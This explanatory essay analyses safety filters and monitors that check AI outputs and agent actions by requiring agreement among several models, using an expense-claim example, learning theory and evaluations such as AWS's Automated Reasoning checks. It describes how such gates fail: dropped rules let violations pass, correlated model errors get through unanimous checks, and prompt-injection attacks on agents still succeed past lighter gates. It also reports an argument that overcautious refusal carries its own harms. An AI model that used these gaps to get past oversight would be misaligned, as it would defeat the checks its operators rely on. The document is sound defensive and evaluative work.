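# Safety filters that abstain when models disagree: what they gain in trustworthiness and lose in coverage

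## Abstention, agreement and the two kinds of coverage

A safety filter is a program that checks what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, before the result takes effect. Many such filters rely on language models, which can misread a policy or a request without any sign of error. One remedy is to put the same question to several models, or to one model several times, and let the filter act only where the answers agree, on the theory that the same chance mistake will rarely appear in every answer. Where the answers differ, the filter abstains, meaning that it gives no verdict or output and the case goes to a fallback such as a person, a retry or a refusal.

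Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays employees' expense claims, and it gives its written expense policy to three models. Each is a generator, meaning a model, or one run of a model, that produces a candidate rule, translation, program or answer. The company adopts a unanimity rule, which keeps only the intersection of the generators' outputs, meaning what all three produce. It can ask the three models about every claim and pay when all three approve. Or it can ask them once to list the rules in the policy, keep the rules that appear on all three lists, and have ordinary code check each claim against those. Disagreement makes the first design stricter, because the claim isn't paid, and the second laxer, because the disputed rule is dropped and claims aren't checked against it.

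### Agreement on verdicts

Suppose that three models each approve 70% of acceptable claims and 10% of unacceptable ones, and that their errors are independent, so one model's mistake on a claim is no evidence that another has made it too. All three then approve an acceptable claim with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, and an unacceptable one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Compared with using a single model, requiring all three to approve cuts wrong approvals a hundredfold and right approvals by about half. A fourth model would reduce wrong approvals to 0.01% and right approvals to 24.0%. Independence is a generous assumption, however. Correlated failure, in which models are wrong on the same inputs more often than they would be if their errors were independent, can raise the 0.1% and, at the extreme, return it to the 10% of a single model.

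The models can also agree on a refusal. All three reject 2.7% of acceptable claims (0.3 cubed) and 72.9% of unacceptable ones (0.9 cubed). If 8,000 of 10,000 claims are acceptable, the expected counts are these:

| | All three approve | All three reject | Models disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable claims | 2,744 | 216 | 5,040 | 8,000 |
| Unacceptable claims | 2 | 1,458 | 540 | 2,000 |
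| Total | 2,746 | 1,674 | 5,580 | 10,000 |

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the filter gives a verdict. If a unanimous refusal counts as a verdict, the filter decides 4,420 claims, so its coverage is 44.2%. Selective risk is the share of those verdicts that are wrong. The filter wrongly refuses 216 claims and wrongly approves 2, so its selective risk is 218 out of 4,420, or 4.9%. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) defined both quantities this way in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, with risk as the average loss over the inputs that receive a verdict.

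Joint risk is the probability that the filter both gives a verdict and is wrong, counted over all inputs. Dividing the same 218 errors by all 10,000 claims gives a joint risk of 2.2%. Since joint risk equals selective risk multiplied by coverage, a designer can lower it just by making the filter answer less often. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call it generalized risk in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, and they say that the choice between the two measures depends on how they will be used. A patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted needs the selective risk, while anyone comparing whole systems before knowing which cases each will accept needs the joint risk.

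Some measures are based only on approvals. Precision is the share of approvals that are right, here 2,744 out of 2,746, or 99.9%. Recall is the share of acceptable items that the filter approves, here 34.3%. The soundness rate is one minus the share of all decisions, abstentions included, that are wrong approvals, here 1 − 2/10,000, or 99.98%. It comes from *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, who built a commercial policy checker at Amazon Web Services. They preferred it to precision because their customers run chatbots with thousands of interactions a day and want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. Precision instead measures how far to trust an approval once it has been given. For a filter that can only approve or abstain, the soundness rate is exactly one minus the joint risk, and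 precision is one minus the selective risk.

The same 10,000 claims give the following figures for four filters, under the same assumption of independence:

| | One model | Two of three agree | All three agree | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 44.2% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 26.0% | 17.8% | 4.9% | undefined |
| Joint risk | 26.0% | 17.8% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Precision | 96.6% | 99.1% | 99.9% | undefined |
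| Recall | 70.0% | 78.4% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Soundness rate | 98.0% | 99.4% | 99.98% | 100% |

A majority vote beats the single model on every error measure and approves more acceptable claims as well. Unanimity is another matter. Moving from two votes to three prevents 54 wrong payments and withholds approval from 3,528 acceptable claims, about 65 for every wrong payment prevented. That may be a good bargain if a wrong payment is ruinous and a clerk can clear the rest by lunchtime, and a poor one otherwise. The soundness rate cannot settle the question, because it moves by about half a percentage point while recall falls by more than half. (A designer need not pick the level of agreement by hand: conformal calibration sets a filter's threshold on labelled examples so that its expected error on similar new cases stays below a chosen level.)

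A filter that always abstains has a perfect soundness rate, because it never approves a claim wrongly. El-Yaniv and Wiener similarly remark that zero risk is trivial for a classifier that abstains on every input. A filter that refused every claim would also score 100%, although its selective risk would be 80%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "rewards abstention", so they report recall beside it. The soundness rate can also be high simply because violations are rare. If only one claim in a hundred broke the policy, an agent that paid every claim without reading it would have a soundness rate of 99%.

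### Agreement on rules

Now let the company ask the models for rules. The policy contains four prohibitions:

- A: no payment without a receipt.
- B: no payment above the spending limit without a manager's signature.
- C: no payment for an expense more than 90 days old.
- D: no payment to anyone but the employee who bore the cost.

One model extracts rules A, B and C, another extracts A, B and D, and the third extracts only A and B. Requiring unanimity keeps only A and B. Both are correct, but without C and D, a claim for a two-year-old taxi ride and a payment to a stranger's bank account now pass.

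If the models had listed permitted expenses instead, intersecting their lists would have restricted the agent. Given {trains, hotels, meals}, {trains, hotels, taxis} and {trains, hotels}, the agent would allow only trains and hotels, and refuse meals and taxis. Intersecting lists of prohibitions gives the agent more freedom, because it drops any prohibition that even one model omits. To get the cautious result from lists of prohibitions, the company would have to take their union and enforce all four prohibitions, including any that a single model had made up.

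A filter that requires agreement on rules can let through a claim that every model's list blocks. Suppose the last model had also found a rule E, against paying a claim that another department has already reimbursed. Every list would then block a claim that is too old, names the wrong payee and duplicates another department's payment. But each list would block it for a different reason, so no reason would have three votes and the filter would let the claim through.

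Rule coverage is the share of a policy's rules that the filter enforces. In the four-rule example it is two out of four, or 50%. This number can't be calculated from the tables of claims above. A filter that enforces only A and B gives a verdict on every claim, so its coverage in the ordinary sense is 100%, and a reader who sees only that figure will not suspect that two rules go unenforced.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a real case close to the imagined one. At Austria's Erste Bank, one model read a lending policy of 90 numbered paragraphs five times and extracted between 34 and 36 rules each time. The runs found 37 distinct rules in total, 33 of which appeared in all five. Requiring unanimity would have dropped four rules; Voboril kept every rule found in at least three runs, which left 36. Strict agreement would probably have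 lost little here, because all 16 rules that an expert had marked as critical appeared in every run. If all 37 rules are genuine, unanimity would have covered at most 33 of 37, or 89%, of the policy's rules, because the policy may also contain rules that the model missed in all five runs.

Some rules cannot be put to a vote because they cannot be formalized, meaning translated from natural language into logic or code that a machine can check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) counts how many requirements in three benchmarks for AI agents symbolic checks, or fixed rules in code, could enforce. Excluding out-of-scope requirements, the counts are 42 of 51, 17 of 18 and 34 of 57. On the third benchmark, a purely symbolic filter would have a rule coverage of at most 60%, even if its generators always agreed.

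The people who measure a filter can also overlook its missing rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for an agent's tool calls, with a majority vote over five extraction runs. They scored it on retail customer-service tasks against a separate, hand-written list of rules. An audit then found violations that this list had missed, such as refunds to the wrong card. After the team added two rules to the list, the measured share of violations among the state-changing calls that the filter admitted rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the calls were the same. The filter had no rule for either of the two policy clauses these rules covered, which accounted for 21 of the 40 violations it admitted. The vote may not have caused these omissions, but whatever the cause, the reported violation rate leaves out violations of any rule that is missing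 from both the filter and the list used to score it.

### Two senses of "sound"

The word "sound" is therefore used in conflicting ways. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, trace it to mathematical logic, where a sound system proves only valid arguments, and observe that in bug detection it has come to mean catching every error of a certain class. Smaragdakis (2016), in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, finds both uses within program analysis. A sound dynamic analysis, which runs the program, warns only of true bugs, while a sound static analysis, which inspects the code, misses none. The coding guidelines of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) call a tool sound if it raises no false alarms, and complete if it misses no violation. Smaragdakis offers the most useful definition, which is that an analysis is sound if whatever it claims is true.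 What soundness guarantees then depends on what the analysis claims.

A filter built on agreed rules treats each rule it keeps as part of the policy and each action it approves as safe. In the expense example, every rule it keeps is in the policy, but some of the actions it approves are unsafe.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) describes the difference in logical terms. A formula that a system enforces must be sufficient for what the policy's author intended: whatever satisfies the formula must satisfy the intent. A formula that someone only relies on need only be necessary, meaning that it asserts no more than the intent guarantees. If the intent is "A and B and C and D", the formula "A and B" is necessary but not sufficient, so enforcing it lets violations through. Voting does not prevent this. In a test on 20 security properties at Amazon Web Services, choosing the formula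 from the largest group of logically equivalent candidates gave an unsafe result in 25% of cases.

If three models never agree about a claim, a filter on verdicts accepts nothing. If they never agree about a rule, a filter on rules has an empty list, which in logic is the formula "True", so it accepts everything even though no rule on the list is wrong. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in program verification, where a specification that requires only "true" of a program's output passes the verifier for any program and rules out no behaviour. The paper calls such a specification sound but incomplete.

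### Where the dropped items go

Whatever the models fail to agree on, a claim or a rule, meets one of a handful of fates:

| Fallback | An undecided claim | A dropped rule |
|---|---|---|
| Default allow | The agent pays it | Nobody enforces the rule |
| Default deny | The agent refuses it | The agent refuses every claim the rule might cover |
| Human review | A clerk decides | The policy's owner confirms or deletes the rule |
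| Retry | The models answer again, perhaps with more information | The models reread the passage, or its owner rewords it |
| Weaker check | A single model's verdict settles it | A model receives the rule as a written instruction |

One filter can use both defaults. When a supporting fact is missing, Yu and colleagues' system silently lets the call pass if the rule is a prohibition and blocks it if the rule is a precondition. *SAGE* (2026), which extracts rules from enterprise guidelines, sent 28.6% of 3,896 extracted rules to human review and rejected none. Voboril provides for human review later, when individual loans are checked, through a "manual review required" verdict.

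Retries take several forms. An and colleagues return an unapproved answer to a language model with the checker's feedback, or pass it to a human expert. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats persistent disagreement between formalizations as a sign that the sentence itself is ambiguous and should be clarified. *Prove What You Can* (2026) comes closest to using a weaker check. Its system breaks an argument into steps and tries to prove each one formally. If it can't translate or prove a step, it leaves that step out of the validated set but doesn't count it against the model. It then labels the answer as fully, partially or not validated.

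## Two theorems on what a filter that never wrongly approves must give up

Requiring three approvals in the expense example made wrong payments rare but still possible. Two theorems show that a filter that never wrongly approves must withhold approval from some things that deserve it. One theorem covers a filter that has to learn the rule from examples. The other covers a filter whose designers know the rule exactly, but which has to apply it to any text a language model might produce.

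### Agreement among all the rules that fit the data

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied learning methods that output a program with three possible answers: "Yes", "No" and "I don't know". They called a method reliable if its program never gives a wrong "Yes" or "No". A method whose program always answers "I don't know" is reliable by this definition, so they also required usefulness, meaning that the program should very probably answer "I don't know" on only a small fraction of inputs. Their method keeps a list of every formula that fits the examples and answers "Yes" or "No" only where all of them agree. In one of their examples, a learner of the tax concept of a dependent could answer "I don't know" about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, and still be useful to nearly every taxpayer.

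El-Yaniv and Wiener turned this idea into a general theory. They start from a class of hypotheses, or candidate rules, that each answer yes or no to every input. The version space is the set of all hypotheses in the class that classify every training example correctly. Under their strategy, the filter answers an input only if all hypotheses in the version space agree on it, and otherwise abstains. If the true rule belongs to the class, it fits the examples and is therefore in the version space, so any unanimous answer is correct. The filter then makes no errors, however few examples it has seen.

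Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each hypothesis labels an input "yes" if it is at or above some cut-off and "no" otherwise. The true cut-off is 0.55, and the learner sees the correct labels at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. These are "no" up to 0.5 and "yes" from 0.6. Every cut-off above 0.5 and up to 0.6 fits these labels, and they disagree only about inputs between 0.5 and 0.6. The learner abstains there and answers everywhere else. If inputs are spread evenly, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is zero.

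No strategy with the same guarantee can answer more often. Suppose another strategy answered "yes" at 0.57. That answer would be wrong if the true cut-off were 0.59, which the strategy can't rule out because it fits all nine examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove the general result in the same way. Wherever two hypotheses that fit the examples disagree, either could be true, so any answer could be wrong.

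How often the strategy abstains depends on the size of the class. For a class of |F| hypotheses and m randomly drawn examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If there are fewer possible inputs than hypotheses, the number of inputs replaces |F|. With 100 hypotheses and δ = 5%, the guaranteed coverage is about 92.8% for 1,000 examples and about 99.3% for 10,000.

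The proof starts with any subset of the hypotheses whose members all agree on at most a share 1 − ε of inputs. The members can all fit the training data only if all m examples fall where they agree, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^|F| subsets, so the probability that at least one such subset fits the data is at most 2^|F| × (1 − ε)^m. Replacing (1 − ε)^m with the slightly larger e^(−εm), setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

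A learner that must always answer can use any hypothesis in the version space, and the standard bound on its error, (ln |F| + ln(1/δ)) / m, grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, that bound is 0.76%, whereas a learner that must never err may have to abstain on up to 7.2% of inputs. A better proof would not close the gap, because El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a class that matches their bound up to a constant factor. The class is like a set of 100 items, exactly one of which is forbidden. Seeing a permitted item rules out only that item, so until the learner sees the forbidden one, it must abstain on every item it has not seen.

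With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can fall to zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this for linear classifiers, which in two dimensions split the plane with a straight line. They place all the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with "yes" on one arc and "no" on the other. The region where every line that fits the training data gives "yes" is bounded by a polygon whose corners are training points on the arc. Because the arc is curved, it touches the polygon only at those corners, so a new input has zero probability of falling inside. The filter therefore abstains on everything new, however many examples it has. If the inputs instead come from a fixed number of Gaussian clusters, the abstention rate for the same class shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, apart from logarithmic factors. The filter is easy to run. It labels the new input "yes" and tests whether a line can still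 separate the data, then does the same with "no", and abstains if both labels work.

*Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) uses a quantity called the star number to describe which classes allow error-free learning. The star number is the largest number of inputs for which some hypothesis in the class can have its answer on any one input changed, with the others kept the same, and still match a hypothesis in the class. If the star number is s, the best worst-case abstention rate after n examples is s/(n + 1), up to a constant factor, and it does not shrink until n exceeds s. Thresholds have a star number of 2, since a cut-off can move past one neighbour on either side. For rectangles, such as a rule that approves claims whose amount and age both lie between set limits, no finite number of examples is enough for error-free learning. If errors are instead allowed at a finite penalty, however large,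 the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of quantities the rectangles restrict.

### Unanimous and wrong

All of this assumes that the true rule is in the class. In the threshold example, suppose the right answer is also "no" from 0.72 to 0.78, a rule that no threshold can express. The training points at 0.7 and 0.8 lie on either side of this interval, so the nine labels and the version space stay the same. Every surviving threshold wrongly answers "yes" throughout the interval. Coverage is still 90%, but the filter now errs on 6% of all inputs, for a selective risk of 6.7%. None of the errors is near the zone where the filter abstains, and consulting more surviving thresholds would not reveal them, because those would also answer "yes".

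A single example inside the stretch would expose the mistake, because no threshold would then fit the data and the version space would be empty. But nine points drawn at random would all miss the stretch 57% of the time, and 50 points would all miss it 4.5% of the time. Rarer exceptions take more examples to detect. One that covers 0.1% of inputs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 random examples.

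*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) covers the case where the true rule may lie outside the class, and gives a weaker guarantee. The learner abstains on some inputs and performs as well as the best hypothesis in the class on the rest. In the example, the best threshold is still 0.55, which is wrong throughout the stretch, so a filter could meet this guarantee and still make the same errors.

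The language models polled by a safety filter are very unlike a version space. The contrast is clearest with *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016), which applies the unanimity rule to translating questions into database queries. Each candidate translation scheme is a table of numbers, and the training examples become linear equations that the table must satisfy. The method picks one table from well inside the set of solutions and a second at random close to it. If the two agree on a new question, then with probability one every solution agrees. On GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, the method had 100% precision even though the data broke some of its assumptions. It recovered 70% of the individual predicates and 59% of the complete queries.

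Two tables are enough there because they stand in for a known set that contains the truth. Three language models don't come from such a set. Their unanimous answer is right if at least one of them is right, but their agreement doesn't prove that one is. Finding out whether models fail together requires measurement, as in later experiments on independently written programs. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026), which applies version-space reasoning to a fixed pool of inputs, still lists "weaker and more realistic assumptions linking agreement to correctness" as future work.

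### Policies that no algorithm can decide

For some policies, a filter that never wrongly approves an output must refuse infinitely many acceptable ones, even if its designers can state exactly which outputs are forbidden. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*.

Here, a policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings of text. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether any given string is forbidden. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. The language model is assumed to be "full", meaning that every finite string is a possible output for some prompt. Under these assumptions, a policy has an exact guard if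 and only if it is decidable. For any other policy, a sound guard must block infinitely many permitted outputs.

Suppose a sound guard wrongly blocks only finitely many permitted strings. Those strings could then be written in a list. To classify any string, we first search through the model's prompts and random seeds until one produces it. The search always ends because the model is full. We then run the guard on that prompt and string. If the guard passes the string, it is permitted, because the guard is sound. If the guard blocks the string, it is permitted exactly when it is on the list. This procedure always finishes with the right answer, so the policy is decidable, which contradicts the assumption. The list therefore cannot be finite, and an engineer who keeps adding exceptions to a sound guard will never finish.

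A policy against programs that ever send a harmful command is undecidable. For any program, one can write a second program that runs the first silently and sends the harmful command if the first halts. Deciding whether the second program is forbidden therefore requires deciding whether the first ever halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs. A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, because a simple scan of the text enforces it exactly.

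Several limits matter in practice, and Amer and colleagues state them themselves:

- A real model stops at some maximum length, so it has only finitely many possible outputs. An exact guard then exists in principle, if only as an enormous lookup table. No algorithm can build the right table for every length, but that does not make the table for a particular system unobtainable or costly.
- Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare ones. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small error rate, some sound guard wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate.
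- A monitor that sees every action of a running program and can stop each one before it happens can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly. It need not predict whether the program will ever try one.

The four expense rules are decidable once a claim's receipt, amount, date and payee are known, so the theorem does not limit a filter that enforces them. Such a filter can still fail if a rule is missing or mistranslated, and some rules cannot be checked symbolically.

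Amer and colleagues also question whether refusing too much is a safe way to err. A research tool might withhold the hypothesis that leads to a remedy, or a security tool might withhold the unfamiliar approach that would reveal a vulnerability. A restriction might also suppress the argument that would have exposed its own defect. They connect this to the theorem with a conditional argument. Suppose a guard must block everything forbidden and also pass any permitted output whose absence could do harm, whichever output that turns out to be. It would then have to pass every permitted output, which would make it exact, but no exact guard exists for an undecidable policy with a full model.

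The condition is very strong. Amer and colleagues acknowledge that several outputs may serve the same need, and a guard that passes one of them may be good enough. Their examples are also hypothetical, and the outputs that the theorem guarantees will be blocked could all be contrived programs that nobody would ask for. The argument does show that a low rate of wrong approvals is not enough to establish that a filter makes people safer, since its refusals also have consequences.

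### The price of a fallible judge

A monitor can block all forbidden actions and no others only if it can tell which actions are forbidden. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. Ordinary code can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient. But a rule against emailing personal information to people outside an approved list requires a judgement about what the email contains, and a model making that judgement will sometimes be wrong.

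Ray proves that a gate that checks each action before it takes effect, and always judges correctly, can enforce a policy without disturbing compliant behaviour only if every violation shows up at some definite step. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it has to allow or block each payment before anyone knows whether a confirmation will follow.

When judgements are fallible, any limit on the share of violations a filter may miss sets a minimum share of compliant actions that it must block. No rule or ensemble that uses the same information can block fewer. Another judge can lower this minimum only if it adds information that the existing scores lack. If violating actions can receive every score that compliant actions receive, a filter that misses no violations must block every action.

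Ray also gives bounds for a gate that blocks when any judge objects, so approval must be unanimous. For the three expense models, the bounds are 0% to 10% for wrong approvals and 30% to 90% for failures to approve acceptable claims, depending on how often the models err on the same claims. If the errors were independent, the rates would be 0.1% and 65.7%.

To measure what such a filter gives up, Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, and set each judge's threshold by conformal calibration. With a target of missing at most 5% of violations, every threshold blocked all the instructions. This was probably due more to the small sample than to the judges. Only 35 instructions were violations, and about half of those were used for calibration. With 18 examples, the method cannot certify a miss rate below 1 in 19, or 5.3%, even for a perfect judge. At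 a target of 10%, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of acceptable instructions.

Ray then ran an agent through 949 episodes with no gate and with each of two gates. The stricter gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls. It cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 25.4% to 18.0%. The lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and left task completion almost unchanged at 24.3%, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the reduction from 45 was not statistically significant.

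A gate's drawbacks also depend on what the agent does after a refusal. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one stops safely, while the other proposes a new violation that the gate must also catch. Logs recorded without the gate don't show this difference. In a paired rerun of 389 tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was running.

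## Amazon's policy checker: three translations that must match

Ray's gates have models judge each action directly. In Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), the policy checker that An and colleagues built at Amazon Web Services (AWS), models only translate a chatbot's answer into logic. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, then determines whether the answer follows from the customer's policy. A mistranslation can still lead to a wrong approval, so ARc has three models translate each answer and abstains unless the translations agree.

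AWS made the service generally available in August 2025 and promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that AI responses follow the customer's rules (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). The solver provides the rigour, but language models write all of its input.

### From a policy document to a verdict

The first stage runs once per policy. ARc splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and logical rules in a standard notation for solvers. If a rule is malformed, the language model receives the error and tries again. ARc then merges variables with similar descriptions and combines the rules into a single policy model. A person can inspect, test and correct it, but doesn't have to. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, so a thorough review can be a large job.

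In the second stage, which runs for every answer, three language models each translate the question and answer into pairs of a premise P, which holds the stated facts, and a conclusion C, which holds the claim. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" has the premise "funds are at least $50" and the conclusion "entry is allowed". For each pair, the solver calculates a confidence score, which is the share of the three translations that entail "if P, then C". Translations can agree even if they are written differently. A translation that contradicts P doesn't count as support, because "if P, then C" is trivially true whenever P is false.

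The default threshold is 3/3. If two models translate the conclusion as "entry is not allowed" and the third as "entry is allowed", the two versions score 2/3 and 1/3, so the verdict is TranslationAmbiguous.

An and colleagues illustrate the other verdicts with a park's admission policy. Regular admission costs $50, and low-season admission costs 75% of that. Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. Credits cost 60 cents for each dollar of value and come in packs of five. Tax adds 10%.

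A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and the chatbot answers no. Without credits, the visit costs $35.75, so the answer looks right. When An and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 to check the answer, both accepted it. But a visitor who buys 15 credits for $9 pays $35.34 in total. The solver finds one case where the visitor can enter and another where they can't, and ARc returns Satisfiable, with both cases as feedback.

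The verdicts are listed below in order of precedence, with further examples from the same park:

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation exceeds a size limit | An answer with hundreds of connected claims |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | One model reads "no" as "yes" |
| NoTranslations | The policy model has no variables for the text | "The café closes at five" |
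| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy model | The visitor says the low-season fee before discounts is $50 |
| Invalid | The policy model and premises disprove the conclusion | "Yes, $20 is enough" |
| Valid | The policy model and premises prove the conclusion | "No, $20 is not enough" |
| Satisfiable | They neither prove nor disprove the conclusion | "No, $35.40 is not enough" |

### How much agreement improved the approvals

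An and colleagues tested ARc on questions from ConditionalQA, a public dataset in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They started with 391 labelled questions and answers about 59 documents; 377 had valid answers and 14 had no answer in the documents. They then altered good items to make 172 faulty ones: 112 Invalid, 56 Satisfiable and 4 Impossible. For instance, deleting a necessary condition turned a Valid answer into a Satisfiable one. They ran ARc three times on all 563 items, using policy models that nobody had vetted. This produced 1,689 decisions, 1,131 on acceptable answers and 558 on unacceptable ones.

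In the table, a Valid verdict counts as an approval and any other verdict as an abstention, so selective risk is the share of approvals that were wrong. The table also includes the rival system LINC and language models that judged the answers directly.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness rate | Selective risk | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% |
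| ARc, 2/3 agreement | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 16.9% |
| ARc, 3/3 agreement | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| Model judges, 3/3 | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% | 32.4% |
| Model judges, 2/3 | 410 | 35 | 97.9% | 7.9% | 36.3% |
| One model judge | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 8.0% | 35.4% |
| One judge, extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% | 55.0% |

Going from one translation to requiring all three to agree prevented 17 wrong approvals and lost 148 right ones, or about nine for each error prevented. Most of the improvement in the soundness rate came from approving less. Total approvals fell from 344 to 179. At the earlier error rate, about 14 of those 179 would have been wrong, and 10 were. So ARc avoided about 13 of the 17 errors by approving fewer answers, and only about 4 because its approvals were more reliable. Even that small gain is uncertain, because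 each item ran three times and the 10 remaining errors could come from as few as four items.

The three translations were far from independent. All three approved 169 acceptable answers and 10 unacceptable ones. If each had approved answers independently at the single translation's rates, all three would have approved about 25 acceptable answers and almost certainly no unacceptable ones. Correlation therefore preserved much of the recall that requiring unanimity would otherwise have lost, but it also accounted for most of the errors that got through.

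A majority rule restored recall in the expense example but not here. Three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, whereas three translations can all differ. The way ARc combines its findings may also matter. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* says that any translation below the threshold adds a TranslationAmbiguous finding, which takes priority over every other finding in the overall result. If the experiment followed the same rule, one dissenting translation could block an approval even at a threshold of 2/3.

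However, disagreement explains only a small part of the low recall. ARc failed to approve 814 of the 1,131 acceptable answers with one translation and 962 when all three translations had to agree. Proving an answer requires every relevant rule and condition, and an automatically extracted policy model may lack some of them. In a side experiment, three model judges received the extracted rules instead of the source document. Their correct approvals fell from 304 to 259 and their wrong approvals from 26 to 18, which suggests that extraction loses some information.

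### Why the designers count errors over all requests

An and colleagues require a soundness rate of at least 99% and use recall to choose among the methods that reach it. The target comes from safety-critical engineering, where "two nines" means 99% reliability. They put soundness first partly because their customers care about errors per request, as described earlier. They also argue that wrongly approving an answer such as "you qualify at 0% interest" does much more harm than wrongly refusing one, because a model can revise a refused answer or a support agent can take over.

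At 10,000 requests a day with the same mix as the test, requiring all three translations to match would reduce wrong approvals from about 160 a day to about 59. The share of approved answers that are wrong would fall by less. In the test, it was about one in 18 when all three had to match, compared with one in 13 for a single translation.

That proportion would change with the quality of the chatbot. If ARc kept the same error rates, its selective risk would be about 1.3% if 90% of the chatbot's answers were acceptable and about 10.7% if only half were. The soundness rate would fall only from 99.8% to 99.1%.

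The choice of measure also affects which method looks best. The single judge with extended thinking had the lowest soundness rate in the table because it approved more answers and so made more wrong approvals in total. But its approvals were slightly more reliable than those of the other model judges, and it approved 3.7 times as many acceptable answers as ARc did at 3/3, with a selective risk only 1.7 percentage points higher.

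LINC is at the opposite extreme. It translates the policy and the question together each time, samples several translations from one model, and takes a majority vote on the solver's verdicts. It wrongly approved only one case, but it failed to formalize 696 of the 1,689 cases. Those failures count as non-approvals, so they lower recall without affecting the soundness rate. Logic-LM, another system that pairs a language model with a solver, failed in 1,149 cases and still had a soundness rate of 98.0%.

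Since the first version of their paper in November 2025, An and colleagues have stated in the abstract that their system "exceeds 99% soundness". They give the recall only in the results.

### One policy model behind all three translations

All three translations use the variables of one policy model, and the solver checks them against the same rules. Requiring the translations to agree therefore doesn't help detect a mistake in those rules.

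An and colleagues found such a mistake in Ryanair's refund policy. The document first says that passengers whose flight operated but who didn't travel get no refund, and lists exceptions later. The language model extracted the general statement and an exception as two independent rules:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund.

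A passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated falls under both rules. When a chatbot correctly told such a passenger they were due a refund, ARc returned Impossible because the rules contradicted each other.

Suppose the extraction had missed the denied-boarding rule. The checker would then label the chatbot's correct "yes" Invalid and an incorrect "no" Valid. If the extraction had instead missed the general rule, the checker would label the correct "yes" Valid. The three translators could agree in all of these cases.

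An answer is Valid only if the rules and premises prove it. Deleting a rule can remove that proof and turn Valid into Satisfiable, but it can't turn Satisfiable into Valid because it can't create a proof. It can't turn Invalid into Valid either, because if consistent rules and premises disprove an answer, no subset of them can prove it. An Impossible result, however, can become Valid. Contradictory formulas prove every statement, so ARc checks for contradictions before it can return Valid. Deleting one of two conflicting rules removes the contradiction and may leave a proof of a wrong answer.

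ARc approves only what its rules prove, so a missing rule usually makes it stricter and lowers its recall. This is nearly the opposite of what happened with the agreed expense rules, where each missing prohibition made the filter laxer.

AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* nevertheless lists a missing rule among the causes of a wrong Valid verdict. Its example is a policy model that grants parental leave to every full-time employee, although the actual policy requires more than 12 months of service. The existing rule proves the wrong answer because it lacks this condition. Adding a second rule that excludes newer employees would change the verdict from Valid to Impossible, since the faulty rule would still be there. AWS also suggests adding the missing condition to the existing rule, which removes the false proof.

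The three models also share the same variable descriptions. AWS warns that a vague description can lead a model to translate "2 years" as 2 months of service rather than 24. If all three models made that mistake, the confidence score would be 1.0.

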